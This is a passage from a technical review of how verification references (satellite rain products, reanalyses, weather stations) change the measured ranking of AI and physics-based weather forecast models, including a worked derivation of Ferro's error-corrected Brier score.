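The PARDIG output may also have a small advantage when scored against IMERG. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues point out that training on IMERG shapes the part of the network that the outputs share. The model also feeds its IMERG forecasts back in as inputs to later steps, and ENS has neither advantage. The team did not measure how much each of these causes contributes, so the 60% figure can't be read as the improvement a user would notice. The results also show little about heavy rain, because the team left out thresholds above 4 mm in six hours, where events were too rare to score reliably.

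The six-week comparison with AIFS ENS in summer 2026 had no IMERG reference, because NASA had not yet released IMERG Final for those weeks. Against MRMS, WeatherNext 3's PARDIG output had the lowest CRPS by some margin. Against gauges, its PARDIG and IMERG outputs scored about the same, and much better than AIFS ENS, which scored better than WeatherNext 2 and ENS. WeatherNext 3's outputs therefore ranked much as they had in 2024, although rain scores over such a short period are noisy.

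### Laxmi, an IMERG-trained version of ECMWF's model

In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google's X lab, retrained ECMWF's AIFS ENS with IMERG rainfall in place of ERA5's. The resulting model, Laxmi, has the same network design, type of training score and main weather variables as AIFS ENS. The two models' training data differ in more than rainfall, because ECMWF finished training AIFS ENS on operational analyses, while Laxmi's developers used ERA5 throughout for everything except rain.

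Laxmi was trained on data from June 2000 to December 2023 and tested on 94 forecasts from 2024, with IMERG as the reference. On day one, its CRPS for daily rain was 19.3% lower than that of AIFS ENS and 20.1% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its lead over AIFS ENS shrank to 3.4% by day ten. Days with more than 50 mm of rain occurred 68% as often in Laxmi's forecasts as in IMERG, compared with about 30% for the other two models.

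IMERG was also the reference for every other test in the study, including those on tropical storms. Laxmi had trained on IMERG, though not on the test years. Holding back those years removes the benefit of having seen the same cases in training, as PARDIG's results show. When Shalev and colleagues scored PARDIG against the satellite radar it had learned from, its critical success index at 1 mm an hour fell about 8%, from about 0.51 in the training years to 0.47 in 2024 and 2025. Its score against MRMS did not drop. Even with the test years held back, Laxmi can still learn and reproduce errors that IMERG makes every year, such as too little rain in a mountain range.

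Schmitt and colleagues' choice of threshold adds to the problem. For heavy rain, they used the 95th percentile of rainfall in IMERG. On day one, Laxmi's Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a forecast based on past IMERG data, was 57% higher than that of AIFS ENS. IMERG's heaviest rain is well above ERA5's in much of the tropics, and more than twice as high around Indonesia, so a model trained on ERA5 rainfall will often forecast too little rain to reach an IMERG threshold. Zhao and colleagues did the reverse, using ERA5 thresholds that probably helped GraphCast.

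How confident an ensemble appears also depends on the reference. The spread-skill ratio divides an ensemble's spread by the error of its mean, and it should be close to 1. On day one it was 0.83 for Laxmi, 0.66 for the physics-based ensemble and 0.50 for AIFS ENS. But if an ensemble's spread and its error against the truth both have a variance of 1, and the reference adds independent errors with a variance of 1, the ratio falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a well-calibrated ensemble looks overconfident. Laxmi learned from IMERG how much its forecasts should scatter around IMERG. The other models did not, so part of their shortfall may be due to disagreement between datasets.

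Some of Laxmi's improvement is probably real. WeatherNext 3's IMERG output also scored better than its ERA5 and HRES output against MRMS, and IMERG matches tropical gauges better than ERA5 does. It is unclear how much of the 19.3% improvement would remain if measured against gauges or radar. The same study includes a coarser pair of models, one trained on each rainfall dataset, but they don't resolve this uncertainty because IMERG was again the only reference.

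The results that go against Laxmi are easier to interpret. Schmitt and colleagues compared forecasts for ten tropical storms that hit India in 2024 and 2025 by counting the storms for which each model had the best Brier score. For rainfall totals of at least 150 mm, Laxmi was best for seven storms, the physics-based ensemble for two and AIFS ENS for one. For at least 250 mm, Laxmi and the physics-based ensemble were best for five each. The physics-based ensemble matched Laxmi at this higher threshold even though the reference should have favoured Laxmi, so it might well have beaten Laxmi if the forecasts had been verified against gauges or radar.

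### Estimating rain from ERA5's other variables

A network trained on ERA5 can gain an advantage when scored against ERA5 only if it can predict ERA5's errors. Moreno and Durran (2026), in *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations*, provide good evidence that it can. They trained a network to estimate the rain in each three-hour period from 13 ERA5 fields for the same period, such as temperature, wind, water vapour and the heat radiated to space. The network does not forecast the weather, its inputs do not include rain, and its 1° grid is coarse.

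One version was trained to match ERA5's rainfall from 1980 to 2018. In the test years, 2022 to 2024, its rainfall had a correlation above 0.9 with ERA5's in most of the world. Much of ERA5's rainfall, including its errors, therefore follows from the large-scale weather, so a forecast model that predicts the large-scale weather well can also reproduce those errors.

Another version had the same design and the same inputs, all from ERA5, but was trained to predict IMERG rainfall. ERA5's rain over land peaks one to two hours earlier in the day than IMERG's, and this version largely corrected the timing. The timing error must therefore come mainly from ERA5's rainfall, not its other fields. This supports the idea that GraphCast's early rainfall peak came from ERA5's rain.

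Moreno and Durran then scored this version and ERA5's own rain against IMERG. The IMERG-trained network won at every rain intensity, on the fractions skill score and the equitable threat score, and it also won on SEEPS. To check the result, they compared both datasets and the network with Stage IV over the central and eastern United States. The results depended on the season:

| Season | Closest to Stage IV | Middle | Furthest from Stage IV |
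|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | IMERG | IMERG-trained network | ERA5 |
| Winter | ERA5 | IMERG | IMERG-trained network |

In summer, the network still beat ERA5 when scored against a dataset it had not trained on, so better training data must have helped. In winter, ERA5 was slightly better. The network's lead when scored against IMERG therefore overstates how well it predicts winter rainfall, at least in this region. This fits the gauge comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which ERA5 did better than IMERG in cold climates.

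The winter result has two limitations. ERA5 usually lacks rainfall measurements, but it takes in some radar data over the United States. Stage IV also uses US radar, so ERA5 may have a small advantage there. The comparison between the two training datasets is also indirect, because the researchers scored ERA5's own rain against Stage IV, not the rain predicted by the ERA5-trained network. ERA5's rain is a reasonable substitute because the network copies it so closely.

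The IMERG-trained network also agreed with Stage IV slightly better than IMERG itself did in the high terrain in the region's west. ERA5's weather fields probably supplied information missing from the satellite data. A model can be more accurate than the dataset it learned from, but scoring it against that dataset would hide this, because every departure from the training data counts as an error.

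### Thirty weather stations in Ecuador

ECMWF has also trained experimental versions of AIFS on IMERG and on MSWEP. *Assessment of high-resolution physical and AI-based precipitation forecasts in the Ecuadorian Tropics* (Iza-Wong, Moldovan and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the standard AIFS, the IFS, GraphCast and a 4 km physics-based model from the European Union's Destination Earth programme. It checks forecasts made one to ten days ahead against 2023 and 2024 readings from 30 stations on the coast and in the Andes.

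The versions trained on IMERG and MSWEP had the smallest bias and the best scores on SEEPS and the equitable threat score. The IMERG version was the best overall and GraphCast the worst. Unlike the Laxmi tests, this test used ground readings, so the result supports a real benefit from better training data. The result is also consistent with ERA5's poor agreement with tropical gauges.

The stations may not be fully independent of the training data, because the gauge data behind MSWEP and IMERG Final could include some of them. If so, the MSWEP version should have gained more, because MSWEP's gauge corrections are daily and IMERG's are monthly. It still came second to the IMERG version, which suggests that any advantage from the overlap was small.

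The ranking changed for extreme rain, where the physics-based models were more reliable and the 4 km model was the best at identifying events. Laxmi's results for the largest storm totals were similar, even though the reference was IMERG. The Ecuadorian study covers one small country and its conference abstract doesn't give the scores, so the size of the gain from the new training data is unknown. Most of the models also forecast too much rain, especially in the Andes, where representativeness error is likely to be large.

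## Weather stations as the reference

Weather stations measure temperature, humidity and wind near the ground, and their readings contain no forecast. They also show the weather at a particular place, which is what most users want to know. Some evaluators therefore use them alongside gridded references, as in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a test of record heat. But stations are not a fully neutral reference, because weather centres feed their readings into analyses, some models now train on them, and most stations are in rich countries. Evaluators must also choose how to compare a grid cell with a single point, and these choices can change which model ranks first.

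### Station readings inside analyses and models

ECMWF uses station temperatures in both ERA5 and its operational analysis. According to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF compares each reading with a short-range forecast for the same place and discards the reading if the two differ by more than 7.5 °C. It then corrects the forecast at each grid point using the 50 nearest readings, assuming typical errors of 1.5 °C for the forecast and 2 °C for a reading. If there were only one station, right at the grid point, its reading would get a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so a reading 2 °C above the forecast would raise the analysis by about 0.7 °C.

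Stations can still serve as a reference, because a forecast started on Monday can't contain Thursday's reading. Station readings affect the comparison mainly through training. A model trained on ERA5 learns to forecast temperatures that have been corrected with station readings, whereas the IFS calculates its 2-metre temperature from its lowest layer of air and the ground. ERA5-trained models may therefore have smaller biases than the IFS at stations, but this advantage may not extend to places without stations.

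Station readings can also introduce errors into an analysis. Over the Ethiopian Highlands, Christensen and colleagues found that on about 7% of days in 2014–2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for 06 UTC were far colder than ERA5, by up to 5 °C, because of an error in ERA5. Several Ethiopian stations often skip the 06 UTC report and send one at 09 UTC, which is noon local time. ERA5's assimilation system then compared a noon reading with a forecast for 9 in the morning. It usually rejected the reading, but sometimes the difference was just under the limit and the reading was accepted. With only 20 to 30 readings covering an area of about 700 by 700 km, the warm error spread across the whole region. Scoring GraphCast against ERA5 there would penalise a good forecast, and so would scoring it directly against the stations if their reporting times were matched just as loosely.

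Some newer models train directly on station readings. WeatherNext 3 does so for temperature and humidity, and so does ObsCast, the model in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). Such a model can learn the quirks of each site, so the evaluations of both models also include scores at stations kept out of training.

### Where the stations stand

The station data behind WeatherNext 3 included about 5,000 airport stations worldwide in 2024, and about 15,000 stations from regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America. A simple average over stations therefore mostly reflects those two continents. Suppose 80% of stations are there, and model A's error is 5% lower than model B's on those two continents but 10% higher elsewhere. Model A's average error over all stations is then 2% lower, even if model B is more accurate over most of the world's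 land. This matters because, as Ramavajjala and Mitra found, ERA5's temperature errors are largest in Asia, South America and southern Africa, which have fewer stations.

Scores also depend on the type of station. *WIND-Bench* (Bazlen, Buster et al., 2026) compared US stations with two-hour forecasts from HRRR, the US weather agency's 3 km model. In the Northeast, the RMSE for wind speed was 1.54 m/s at airports and 3.10 m/s at other stations. On average, the forecast winds were too strong by 0.39 m/s at airports and 2.66 m/s elsewhere. Airports are flat and open, while many other stations are near trees and some measure wind below 10 metres, the height of HRRR's forecasts. Adding the other stations would therefore favour a model whose winds are generally too weak, even if its forecasts for open ground were worse.

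### From a grid cell to a point

To compare a gridded forecast with a station's observations, an evaluator first has to estimate the forecast at the station's location. The simplest method takes the value at the nearest grid point. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding points. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues found that the nearest point gave worse scores, especially for coarser forecasts, so the choice of method can widen or narrow the gap between a fine-grid model and a coarse one. Interpolation can be worse near a coast, though. If a coastal station lies 40% of the way from a land point at 14 °C to a sea point at 8 °C, interpolation gives 11.6 °C, which is probably too cold for a station on land.

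The next step is to correct temperature for height, because air usually gets colder with altitude and a model's smoothed terrain can be hundreds of metres above or below the real station. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), ECMWF's first assessment of Pangu-Weather, applied a height correction, as did Rasp, Babenko and colleagues for forecasts on 0.25° and 0.1° grids. The correction multiplies the height difference by a lapse rate, the rate at which temperature falls with height. A common average is 6.5 °C per kilometre, while ECMWF's analysis system uses 4.5 °C.

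In this invented example, a station at 300 m reads 8.0 °C. The terrain there is at 400 m in model A and 800 m in model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the model's own terrain | 6.6 °C | 4.9 °C |
| Error without correction | −1.4 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Error with 4.5 °C per km | −0.95 °C | −0.85 °C |
| Error with 6.5 °C per km | −0.75 °C | +0.15 °C |

Model A scores better without the correction only because its terrain is closer to the station's height. Model B scores better with the correction, by a margin that depends on the lapse rate. No fixed rate suits every day. On a clear winter night, cold air can collect in a valley and leave the station colder than the slopes above it, so the correction increases the error of a forecast for the higher terrain.

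### Which readings to keep

Stations sometimes report wrong values, so evaluators filter the readings. The strictest quality control in MADIS, a US government database that collects readings from many networks, compares each reading with those from neighbouring stations. This works badly in mountains, where strong winds can be very local. Bazlen and colleagues found that it kept only 52% of Colorado's wind readings above 10 m/s in 2021, and fewer than one in ten of those between 20 and 25 m/s. On December 30, 2021, when a windstorm drove the Marshall Fire through Boulder County, it rejected 33 of the county's 66 readings for 2 p.m., including those from all four airports. The remaining readings averaged 5.9 m/s, compared with 9.8 m/s for those that passed the researchers' own checks. A model that underestimates strong winds would look much better against the filtered data.

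Another method is to drop readings that differ too much from a model or reanalysis. Ramavajjala and Mitra removed temperatures more than 20 °C away from ERA5, and *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) also uses ERA5 to find outliers. A 20 °C limit probably removes little besides faulty readings, but a tight limit would remove the cases in which ERA5 is most wrong, which would favour models trained on ERA5. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues used limits of 5 °C and 5 m/s for WeatherNext 3's training data, but for scoring they relied only on the quality flags supplied with the readings.

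Automatic checks can also miss a working instrument in the wrong place. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid* (2015) left out the station at Berlin's Alexanderplatz because its winds were so strong that they seemed to have been measured at the top of the television tower.

### Wind at 12 stations in northern Norway

Wind is harder to verify than temperature because trees, buildings and terrain affect it over short distances. Networks also measure it differently. US fire-weather stations typically report 10-minute averages at 6.1 m above the ground, while US airport stations report two-minute averages at 8 to 10 m. Over short grass, a 10 m/s wind at 10 m is roughly 0.9 m/s weaker at 6.1 m, so a perfect forecast of the 10 m wind would appear too strong against the lower station. Bazlen and colleagues could not correct for this because some networks do not publish their instrument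 heights.

Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, found that the wind ranking of HRES relative to two machine-learning models reversed when the reference changed from weather stations to ERA5. They scored forecasts for 6 to 72 hours ahead from 2016 to 2022 against observations at 12 stations and against ERA5 at the same places. The table gives the RMSE in m/s.

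| Reference | HRES | GraphCast | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| ERA5 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.24 |

HRES ranks first against the weather stations and last against ERA5. GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 do better against ERA5 because they were trained on it and started from it. Starting them at midnight also gave them ERA5's longer look-ahead, and the researchers used HRES on a 0.25° grid, much coarser than its own. Both choices should have hurt HRES at the stations, so they can't explain why it ranks first there.

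GraphCast's error is 13% lower than that of HRES when measured against ERA5, but at the stations HRES has the lower error, by less than 2%. ERA5 differs from the station readings by 2.71 m/s. Even a perfect forecast of ERA5 would have left about 85% of GraphCast's mean squared error at the stations. This large shared error makes real differences between the models hard to see.

When Chen and colleagues resampled the days, all the small differences were significant, so HRES really was slightly better at these 12 stations. When they resampled the stations, only HRES's lead over FourCastNet 3 was significant, and only narrowly. The result may therefore not hold at other stations in the region.

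The order changed again for cases with observed winds of at least 10.8 m/s. FourCastNet 3 had the lowest RMSE, 5.77 m/s, and HRES the highest, 6.05 m/s. Selecting only cases with strong observed winds favours any model that tends to forecast stronger winds, because it leaves out the cases in which the model forecast a strong wind that did not occur. FourCastNet 3 had the largest errors of the three when the observed wind was light, which suggests that this effect contributed to its ranking first.

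### Pangu-Weather in Norway, before and after correction

Forecasters have long used statistical correction to adapt model output to individual stations. They use past forecasts and readings to estimate a model's typical error at each station. If one model is always 2 °C too cold at a station and another has no bias, and both have random errors of 2 °C, their RMSEs are 2.8 and 2.0 °C before correction and both 2.0 °C after it.

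In *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model*, Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad (2024) ran an early test of how correcting forecasts with station readings affects a ranking. They compared Pangu-Weather with HRES, ENS and MEPS, a regional physics-based ensemble with a 2.5 km grid, at 183 Norwegian stations for up to 60 hours ahead. For each model, they trained a small neural network on the forecasts and readings from 2021. The network took in the forecast, lead time, time of year and station identity, and produced a probability distribution. They then tested the corrected forecasts on data from 2022.

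Before correction, MEPS was clearly best. Pangu-Weather was slightly better than the ECMWF models for temperature and slightly worse for wind. Its temperature lead came mostly from a smaller bias, as the ECMWF forecasts were too cold on average. Bremnes and colleagues were surprised that Pangu-Weather did not share this bias, since its terrain is about as coarse as theirs. The reason may be that it was trained on station-corrected ERA5 temperatures.

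Correction reduced the errors of Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF models by up to about 50% for temperature. For wind, it cut the CRPS by up to about 50% for ENS and 35% for MEPS. The models with coarser grids gained most because more of their error was systematic. Bremnes and colleagues then counted the combinations of station and lead time in which one corrected model had a significantly better CRPS than another:

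| Compared with Pangu-Weather | Temperature: Pangu-Weather better | Temperature: other model better | Wind: Pangu-Weather better | Wind: other model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 33.6% | 27.9% | 27.5% | 28.9% |
| ENS | 28.4% | 39.1% | 15.2% | 50.4% |
| MEPS | 14.4% | 45.5% | 7.0% | 54.8% |

MEPS still led, but by less, and Pangu-Weather and HRES were nearly tied. For temperature, ENS moved ahead of Pangu-Weather, partly because the score changed. The earlier order was based on absolute error, which uses only a single value from each ensemble, while the CRPS also gives ENS credit for indicating how uncertain each forecast is.

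Correction makes the comparison fairer to models with coarse grids, but it needs a record of past readings at each station. A simple correction also removes only steady differences between a station and its grid cell. *Vernier* (2026), which describes a network that adds local detail to HRRR forecasts, points out that many differences between a station and its cell change with the weather, as when a valley is calm at night below a windy ridge.

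### WeatherNext 3 at stations kept out of training

WeatherNext 3 builds this kind of correction into the forecast model. One output predicts temperature and humidity at any point from its elevation and whether it is on land or sea. The team trained this output on station readings while holding the weights of the rest of the network fixed. They kept a random 5% of stations out of training and used the airport stations among them, roughly 250, to score the 2024 forecasts.

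At short lead times, the station output's CRPS for 2-metre temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. Its errors were only a few percent lower at the stations it had trained on than at other stations, so it had not simply memorised the sites.

Most of this gain seems to come from training on stations. WeatherNext 3 also forecasts temperature on a 0.1° grid, with ECMWF's analysis as the training target. Those gridded forecasts also did well at the stations, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues attribute to the finer grid, but the station output had substantially smaller errors. Wind has no station output and improved by only about 5%, although noise in the wind readings also reduces percentage differences.

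Some of the improvement may come from a more realistic spread. ENS predicts averages over grid cells, so its members spread too little for a single point, while the station output learned the local scatter from the readings. Suppose local effects scatter the readings around an unbiased forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The expected CRPS is 1.20 °C if all the ensemble members agree, and 0.85 °C, or 29% lower, if their spread matches this scatter around the same centre. Real ensembles do have some spread, so the actual gain would be smaller.

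The 40% figure therefore compares a forecast adapted to stations with one that had only a height correction. Users of the raw ENS forecast would get the full benefit, but many weather services already correct ENS statistically. The Norwegian study suggests that such correction can reduce errors by a similar amount, though it used the stations' past records and was tested in difficult terrain. WeatherNext 3 achieved its gain at stations that were not in its training data, which is harder. A test against a corrected ENS at the same stations would show how much of its lead remains.

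### What to expect from a model trained on a reanalysis

Most machine-learning models still learn only from analyses. In *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*, Wahl (2026) of the German weather service examines what station scores can show about these models. Developers of physics-based models check and adjust them against observations, but a model trained to reproduce ERA5 should have about the same errors at stations as ERA5. Larger errors may mean that it reproduces ERA5 poorly, while smaller errors mean that it must have gained information elsewhere.

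Wahl divides the variation in station temperatures that the reanalysis and the forecast explain into a part that both explain and parts that only one explains. Suppose that ERA5 explains 80% of the variation in a station's temperature, a forecast explains 75%, and the two together explain 82%. Then 73% is common to both, 7% is only in ERA5, and 2% is only in the forecast. When two models have similar errors, an evaluator can use this split to see which one has added information.

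Earlier results fit Wahl's expectation. Ramavajjala and Mitra scored ERA5 and forecasts of up to 48 hours from the IFS and a version of FourCastNet against stations worldwide for 2020. FourCastNet's errors largely matched ERA5's, and all three had nearly identical errors for most variables and regions. The lead that machine-learning models have when scored against ERA5 mostly disappeared.

Antarctica is a harder test because it has so few stations. In *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations* (2026), Guk compared monthly mean winds at four low-altitude stations from 2018 to 2020 with ERA5 and GraphCast's 24-hour forecasts. GraphCast was close to ERA5, but ERA5 differed substantially from the station readings, and GraphCast differed from them even more at three of the four stations. GraphCast would therefore have looked accurate if scored only against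 ERA5. The result is preliminary, and the study includes no other forecast model, so it can't show whether a ranking would change.

Training on stations does not solve the problem in regions that have very few of them. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3's station output is poorly constrained in Antarctica. During development, it also had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The team reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. Scores at the held-out stations did not get worse, but the biases had not shown up in them either, because the held-out stations were a random sample and so were concentrated in the same places as the training stations.

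## Seasonal wind forecasts, and scores that allow for errors in the reference

The TIGGE comparisons showed that the choice of reference also matters when none of the models uses machine learning. Researchers found the same for seasonal wind forecasts and tested a way to correct a score for errors in the reference.

### Choosing between seasonal wind forecasts

A seasonal forecast gives the chance that a coming month or season will be, for example, windier than normal. These forecasts usually come from physics-based models run months ahead. Wind-energy companies use them to estimate how much electricity their turbines will produce and to plan maintenance.

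Ramon Gamon (2022), in *High-quality observations for improved seasonal predictions. Implications for the wind energy sector*, collected wind records from 222 tall masts around the world and compared them with global reanalyses. ERA5 agreed best with the mast records. In some areas, however, representativeness errors were too large for gridded winds to be reliable.

Ramon Gamon also found that a system's Brier score depends strongly on the reference, so the choice of reference can affect which system looks best. Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncertainties in the observational reference* that evaluators misjudge a system's skill when they pick a reference arbitrarily, whether it is a reanalysis or a set of stations.

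Scores for seasonal forecasts are sensitive to the reference partly because there are few cases to score. Suppose an evaluator has 25 winters, and a system gave one of them a 60% chance of being in the windiest third. If one reference puts that winter just above the threshold and another puts it just below, the forecast's Brier score changes from 0.16 to 0.36, which shifts the 25-year average by 0.008. Always forecasting a one-third chance gives an average score of about 0.222. Measured against that baseline, the shift changes the system's skill by 3.6 percentage points, and seasonal systems often differ by no more than that.

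*Seasonal to annual ocean forecasting skill* reports that the choice of reanalysis also considerably affected the measured skill of ten-month ocean forecasts, mostly in the first three months, when the forecasts' own errors are still small.

Ramon and colleagues considered two ways to deal with an uncertain reference. One is to use an ensemble reanalysis, such as ERA5-EDA, the coarser ten-member ensemble that comes with ERA5. The spread of its members shows where the reanalysis is uncertain, and they found this better than relying on a single reanalysis. But all ten members come from the same model, so their spread can't reveal errors they share. The other way is to change the score. Ramon and colleagues compared two published methods and recommended scores corrected for errors in the reference.

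### How a proper score can prefer the worse forecast

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) treats the reference as an imperfect measurement of the truth. A proper score rewards good forecasts of the reference, which are not always good forecasts of the truth.

For an event that either happens or does not, two error rates describe the reference. The false-event rate, r0, is the chance that the reference shows an event that did not happen. The miss rate, r1, is the chance that it lacks an event that did happen. Suppose r0 is 0.02 and r1 is 0.3, as might be the case for strong winds in a reanalysis that smooths them out. If the true chance of the event is 50%, the reference shows it with a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.36. A forecaster who says 36% will then beat one who correctly says 50%:

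| Expected Brier score | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| Against the reference | 0.250 | 0.230 |

Neither forecaster knows on which days the reference is wrong, but the second has learned that it shows the event too rarely. This differs from the earlier case of a reference with independent random errors, which make a ranking by mean squared error less certain but do not change it. Errors about a yes-or-no event always depend on the truth, because a reference can miss an event only when it happened and falsely report one only when it did not.

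Ferro adds that changes in the quality of the reference can hide real changes in the forecasts. Suppose the event happens half the time and a forecaster is always right. With the error rates above, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.16. If a better reference cuts the miss rate to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06, although the forecasts have not changed. A similar improvement in score could hide a real decline in an imperfect system.

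### The corrected Brier score

Ferro's solution is a score that an evaluator computes from the reference but whose average equals the Brier score against the truth. For a forecast probability f and an outcome y in the reference, coded 1 or 0, it is

corrected score = (f − y)² + r_y × [(f − y)² − (f − 1 + y)²] / (1 − r0 − r1)

where r_y is r1 if the reference shows the event and r0 if it does not. The first term is the ordinary Brier score. The bracket compares it with the score the forecast would have received if the reference had shown the opposite, and the error rates determine how much of that difference to add.

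The proof is short. Let a = (f − 1)², the Brier score if the event happened, and b = f², the score if it did not. Let D = 1 − r0 − r1. The corrected score is then

- a + r1(a − b)/D if the reference shows the event
- b − r0(a − b)/D if it does not

Suppose the event happened. The reference shows it with probability 1 − r1 and misses it with probability r1, so the average corrected score is

(1 − r1) × [a + r1(a − b)/D] + r1 × [b − r0(a − b)/D]

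= a − r1(a − b) + r1(a − b) × (1 − r1 − r0)/D

The last fraction is D/D = 1, so the two terms in (a − b) cancel and leave a. If the event did not happen, the reference shows it with probability r0, and the average is

r0 × [a + r1(a − b)/D] + (1 − r0) × [b − r0(a − b)/D]

= b + r0(a − b) − r0(a − b) × (1 − r0 − r1)/D

which equals b. In both cases, the average is exactly the Brier score against the truth.

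With the same error rates, D = 0.68. For a forecast of 80%, the corrected score is 0.04 + 0.3 × (0.04 − 0.64)/0.68 = −0.225 if the reference shows the event, and 0.64 + 0.02 × (0.64 − 0.04)/0.68 = 0.658 if it does not. When the event happened, the corrected score averages 0.7 × (−0.225) + 0.3 × 0.658 = 0.04, which is the true score, (0.8 − 1)². When it did not happen, the average is 0.98 × 0.658 + 0.02 × (−0.225) = 0.64, which is again the true score, 0.8². In the earlier example, the correction gives the forecasters who said 50% and 36% their true scores of 0.250 and 0.270, which restores the right order.

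The corrected score can be negative, unlike an ordinary Brier score. Negative values offset the cases in which the reference misses the event and the forecast gets too large a penalty, so only averages over many cases are useful. Machine-learning researchers use the same correction to train classifiers on examples with some wrong labels, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes, and *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that it can turn a positive loss negative there too.

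The correction also makes the scores noisier. For the 80% forecast, the ordinary score differs by 0.60 depending on whether the reference shows the event, while the corrected score differs by 0.88. The correction multiplies this difference by 1/D, which is 1.47 here, so the evaluator needs roughly 1.47², or 2.2, times as many cases for the same precision. If D were 0.05, the factor would be 20 and the evaluator would need about 400 times as many. D measures how informative the reference is about the truth. At D = 0, the reference shows the event equally often whether or not it happened, so no correction is possible.

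### Corrections for temperature and wind speed

For numerical forecasts, random errors in the reference generally favour forecasts with too much spread, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains. An example is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the reference value y, where lower is better. For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the score depends on (y − μ)²/σ². *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) shows that Ferro's approach amounts to subtracting the reference's error variance from (y − μ)².

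Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 around the forecast mean, and the reference adds independent errors with a variance of 1. Forecast A has the right variance, 1, and forecast B has a variance of 2.

| Expected log score | Forecast A (variance 1) | Forecast B (variance 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Against the reference | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| Against the reference, corrected | 1.42 | 1.52 |

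B wins against the reference because its variance matches that of the reference values. An evaluator can also reverse this ranking by adding the reference's errors to the forecasts before scoring, which raises A's variance to 2 and B's to 3. This restores the right order, but the scores still depend on how noisy the reference is, so they aren't comparable between references. Ferro's correction both restores the right order and makes the scores comparable.

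Naveau and Bessac propose another correction. For each value in the reference, they work out how likely each possible true value is and then average the ordinary score over those possibilities. The resulting score is never negative and has the same average over all cases as Ferro's, and they prove that its variance is never larger. For the 80% forecast above, if the event happens half the time, the score is 0.057 when the reference shows the event and 0.499 when it does not.

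However, the evaluator must know both how the reference errs and how the truth is distributed. The equality of the averages also holds only for a fixed forecast. Real forecasts change from case to case, and a good one contains information about the truth that the reference lacks. If the evaluator assumes a 50% chance of the event every time, a forecaster who is always right scores 0.249, hardly better than the 0.250 of one who always says 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator must assume a distribution that reflects what was knowable on each occasion, which is difficult without relying on some forecast.

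### Finding the error rates

All these corrections require knowledge of how the reference errs. For yes-or-no events, the natural method is to count the reference's errors against a better dataset. If masts recorded 200 windy months and the reanalysis missed 60 of them, r1 is 0.3. If the masts also recorded 400 non-windy months and the reanalysis showed 8 of them as windy, r0 is 0.02. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* describes an earlier method that also allows expert opinion where no better dataset exists, as with tornado sightings and pilots' reports of icing.

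The correction is most useful when a better dataset covers only some places or years and the evaluator can apply the error rates estimated there to the rest. If the better dataset covered every place and date, the evaluator could score the forecasts against it directly. Applying the rates to other places is risky for wind, because Ramon Gamon found that the errors of reanalyses vary greatly from place to place. Rates estimated at masts on flat land, for example, would probably be too low in the mountains.

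Using the wrong rates can also leave the ranking wrong. If an evaluator in the earlier example assumed a miss rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the forecast of 36% would score 0.238 and the correct forecast of 50% would score 0.250. With an assumed miss rate of 0.2, the two would be nearly tied.

For numerical forecasts, the evaluator needs to know how large the reference's errors are. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) applied its method to hourly winds at a station in Wisconsin in January 2012, using forecasts from a model with a 25 km grid. It represented the station's uncertainty by a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a figure taken from *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (Pinson and Hagedorn, 2012). That may suit the instrument, but it is probably too small to cover representativeness error as well. In northern Norway,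 where the terrain is much rougher, ERA5 differed from the stations by 2.71 m/s.

### When forecast and reference share errors

Ferro's correction also requires the forecast and the reference to be independent given the truth, so once it is known whether the event happened, the forecast should give no further information about whether the reference is right. The proof relies on this assumption when it uses the same r0 and r1 whatever the forecast was. A model trained on the reference is likely to violate the assumption, because it tends to give low probabilities where the reference tends to miss events. A forecast scored against its own analysis is also likely to violate it.

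*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* points out that the rule can also fail when the forecast and the reference have nothing in common. Suppose the event is a wind above 12 m/s. On a day with 11.9 m/s, a small error is enough for the reference to show the event, whereas on a day with 4 m/s the error would have to be very large. A good forecast also gives the event a higher probability on the 11.9 m/s day. The forecast therefore gives some information about the reference's error, even though the event happened on neither day.

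The UK Met Office had a similar problem with numerical scores. Slides from an ECMWF workshop (2007) show that its wind forecasts had a lower RMSE against an analysis than against observations, even after correction for observation error. The corrected RMSE should be the error against the truth, and verifying against an analysis whose errors were independent of the forecast errors could only give a higher value. The slides suggest that either the observation error was underestimated or the analysis and forecast errors were correlated.

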